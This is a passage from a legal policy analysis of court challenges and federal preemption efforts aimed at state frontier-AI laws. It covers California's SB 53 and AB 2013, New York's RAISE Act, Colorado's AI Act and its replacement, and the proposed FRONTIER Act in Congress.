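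None of these documents can invalidate SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Being on the Commerce list could cost a state federal broadband money and make a lawsuit more likely, but the judge would apply the same constitutional tests as before. An executive order also isn't an act of Congress, so it doesn't end the congressional silence on which the dormant Commerce Clause depends.

If the Justice Department sued on its own, it would have some advantages over a private company. It could sue California itself, because a state's immunity doesn't protect it from suits by the United States. It could also get a broader remedy, because complete relief for the federal government might require the state to stop enforcing a provision against everyone. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the federal government blocked three parts of Arizona's immigration law in a single case.

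But Jung notes that the department faces greater challenges in cases it brings alone. One likely difficulty is explaining how a burden on an AI lab injures the United States, since the dormant Commerce Clause usually protects private traders. The department could cite *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let the government go to court to end a railroad strike that was obstructing interstate commerce and the mail. But a state law requiring safety documents obstructs commerce much less obviously than a strike does.

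### xAI against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9.

xAI's complaint against Colorado's AI Act included a Commerce Clause claim. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, summarize it as a claim that the law regulated out-of-state actors and burdened interstate commerce. Critics make the same two arguments against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But the complaint's six claims relied mainly on the First Amendment and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. xAI argued that developing a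 model is an expressive act and that Colorado was in effect demanding a redesign.

On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, but raised only an equal protection claim. It argued that the act pushed companies to discriminate in order to avoid unequal results between groups, and that an exemption for systems meant to increase diversity permitted discrimination outright. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the department's complaint doesn't mention interstate effects, and its press statement doesn't mention the Task Force.

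A federal statute gives the department a right to join certain equal protection cases about race, sex or religion, which may help explain its choice. It has no comparable right to join a case over a dormant Commerce Clause claim, so it would need the judge's permission or have to file its own suit. The equal protection theory would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act because neither regulates discrimination by AI systems.

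On the day the department stepped into the Colorado case, all three parties asked the court to pause it, and Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the act or any replacement until he had finished writing rules. A magistrate judge approved the arrangement on April 27 without deciding whether the act was constitutional. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order bars the state from penalizing violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Jung overstates this outcome in writing that the Task Force "won its first legal challenge" in Colorado.

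Governor Jared Polis then signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a law about transparency and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's case delays it.

The repeal removed the law that the lawsuit originally challenged. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that some or all of the claims might now be moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer make any difference. The legal news site LawFuel described the case as still technically active and said the pause on enforcement extended to the new law. xAI can challenge the new law by amending its complaint, and McDermott, in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, expected both xAI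 and the Justice Department to challenge it.

A ruling on the Commerce Clause count in the Colorado case, if one ever comes, would do little to resolve the same question about SB 53. Colorado's original act defined a developer as a person doing business in the state, wording that both California bills lack. A decision that Colorado's law was within the state's territorial reach would leave open whether a law without that limit is too.

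### xAI against California

xAI's earlier suit, filed in December 2025, concerned AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of the data they trained on. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak and was too vague. It didn't bring a Commerce Clause claim.

One likely reason is that AB 2013 applies to systems that developers make available "to Californians", which leaves little room for a territorial objection. SB 53 omits that phrase. Arguments about trade secrets and free speech don't depend on where the company is.

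The trial judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California urged the appeals court to affirm, arguing that the law serves an important interest in transparency. The appeal could matter to SB 53 even without a Commerce Clause claim, because both statutes raise a similar free speech question about how far a state can make a developer describe its own models. A decision for xAI would give other labs a reason to challenge SB 53 on free speech grounds first.

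### What Congress could change

Congress can end the Commerce Clause dispute by overriding state frontier AI laws, in which case courts would decide only which laws the federal statute covers. It can also end the dispute by authorizing the state laws. After Congress gave states authority over insurance, the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax that applied only to out-of-state insurers in *Prudential Insurance v. Benjamin* (1946). But the Court said in *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984) that Congress must make its permission "unmistakably clear".

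The Senate's best-known vote on state AI laws left the law unchanged. In mid-2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on those laws into a large budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters of state regulation can fairly cite the margin as a sign of political support, but it has no effect on Commerce Clause doctrine. One chamber's vote to drop a proposal isn't a statute and doesn't clearly establish what states may do. Senators could have voted to remove the moratorium because they disliked its length or its place in a budget bill.

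On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years after enactment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this provision could override the state frontier developer laws.

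Some of the draft's exceptions could also have led to lawsuits. The draft preserved laws of general application and laws governing activities after development, including deploying, distributing or offering an AI product. A requirement to report on a model's internal use looks like regulation of development, but SB 53's transparency report, which a developer must publish when it releases a model, might fall under the exception for deployment. A state could therefore have lost the ability to enforce only part of its statute. After three years it could have enforced the whole statute again, and any constitutional doubts would have remained.

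The proposal met immediate opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A commission of House Democrats rejected it as a basis for dialogue, according to Jung, and Anthropic argued that courts should read any preemption narrowly.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the states but covers only developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which ties the bill to Congress's commerce power. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would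 have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act gives a state.

The new bill drops the three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill's preemption would start immediately and never expire. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in this field. "New" could refer only to future laws, which would spare those already in force, such as SB 53, or it could refer to any duty beyond those in the federal act. If the bill preempted existing state laws immediately, developers might have no legal duty to publish a framework for up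 to a year, since the federal one wouldn't be due until then.

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September 9. The bill will expire if Congress hasn't passed it by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### New York's deadline

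The RAISE Act's registration deadline falls two days earlier, on January 1. The state's new AI office, DIGIT, opened its online portal on November 10. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes. She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it and said hiring was under way.

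These preparations help a challenger show that its case is ripe, or definite enough for a court to decide. A large developer with a model in New York faces a fixed date, a form to complete and a daily penalty for not filing. With a dedicated enforcement team in place, the state could hardly call the threat of enforcement imaginary, so the developer could sue over the registration requirement now.

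Other objections would be premature because nobody yet knows how large DIGIT's fees will be or what any further reports it requires will cost. The judge in the climate-disclosure case dismissed the territorial claim against SB 253 for a similar reason.

A challenger also has to consider whether the law will change. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposed second version that would require audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more power to scrutinize how companies develop models, and potentially limit the computing resources they use. If New York enacted it while a suit was pending, the developer might have to rewrite its complaint, as xAI may have to do in Colorado, though it would then be challenging a heavier burden. A company that expects the law to change might therefore register on time, state in writing that it disputes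 the act's reach, and sue later over duties that cost it more than completing the registration form.
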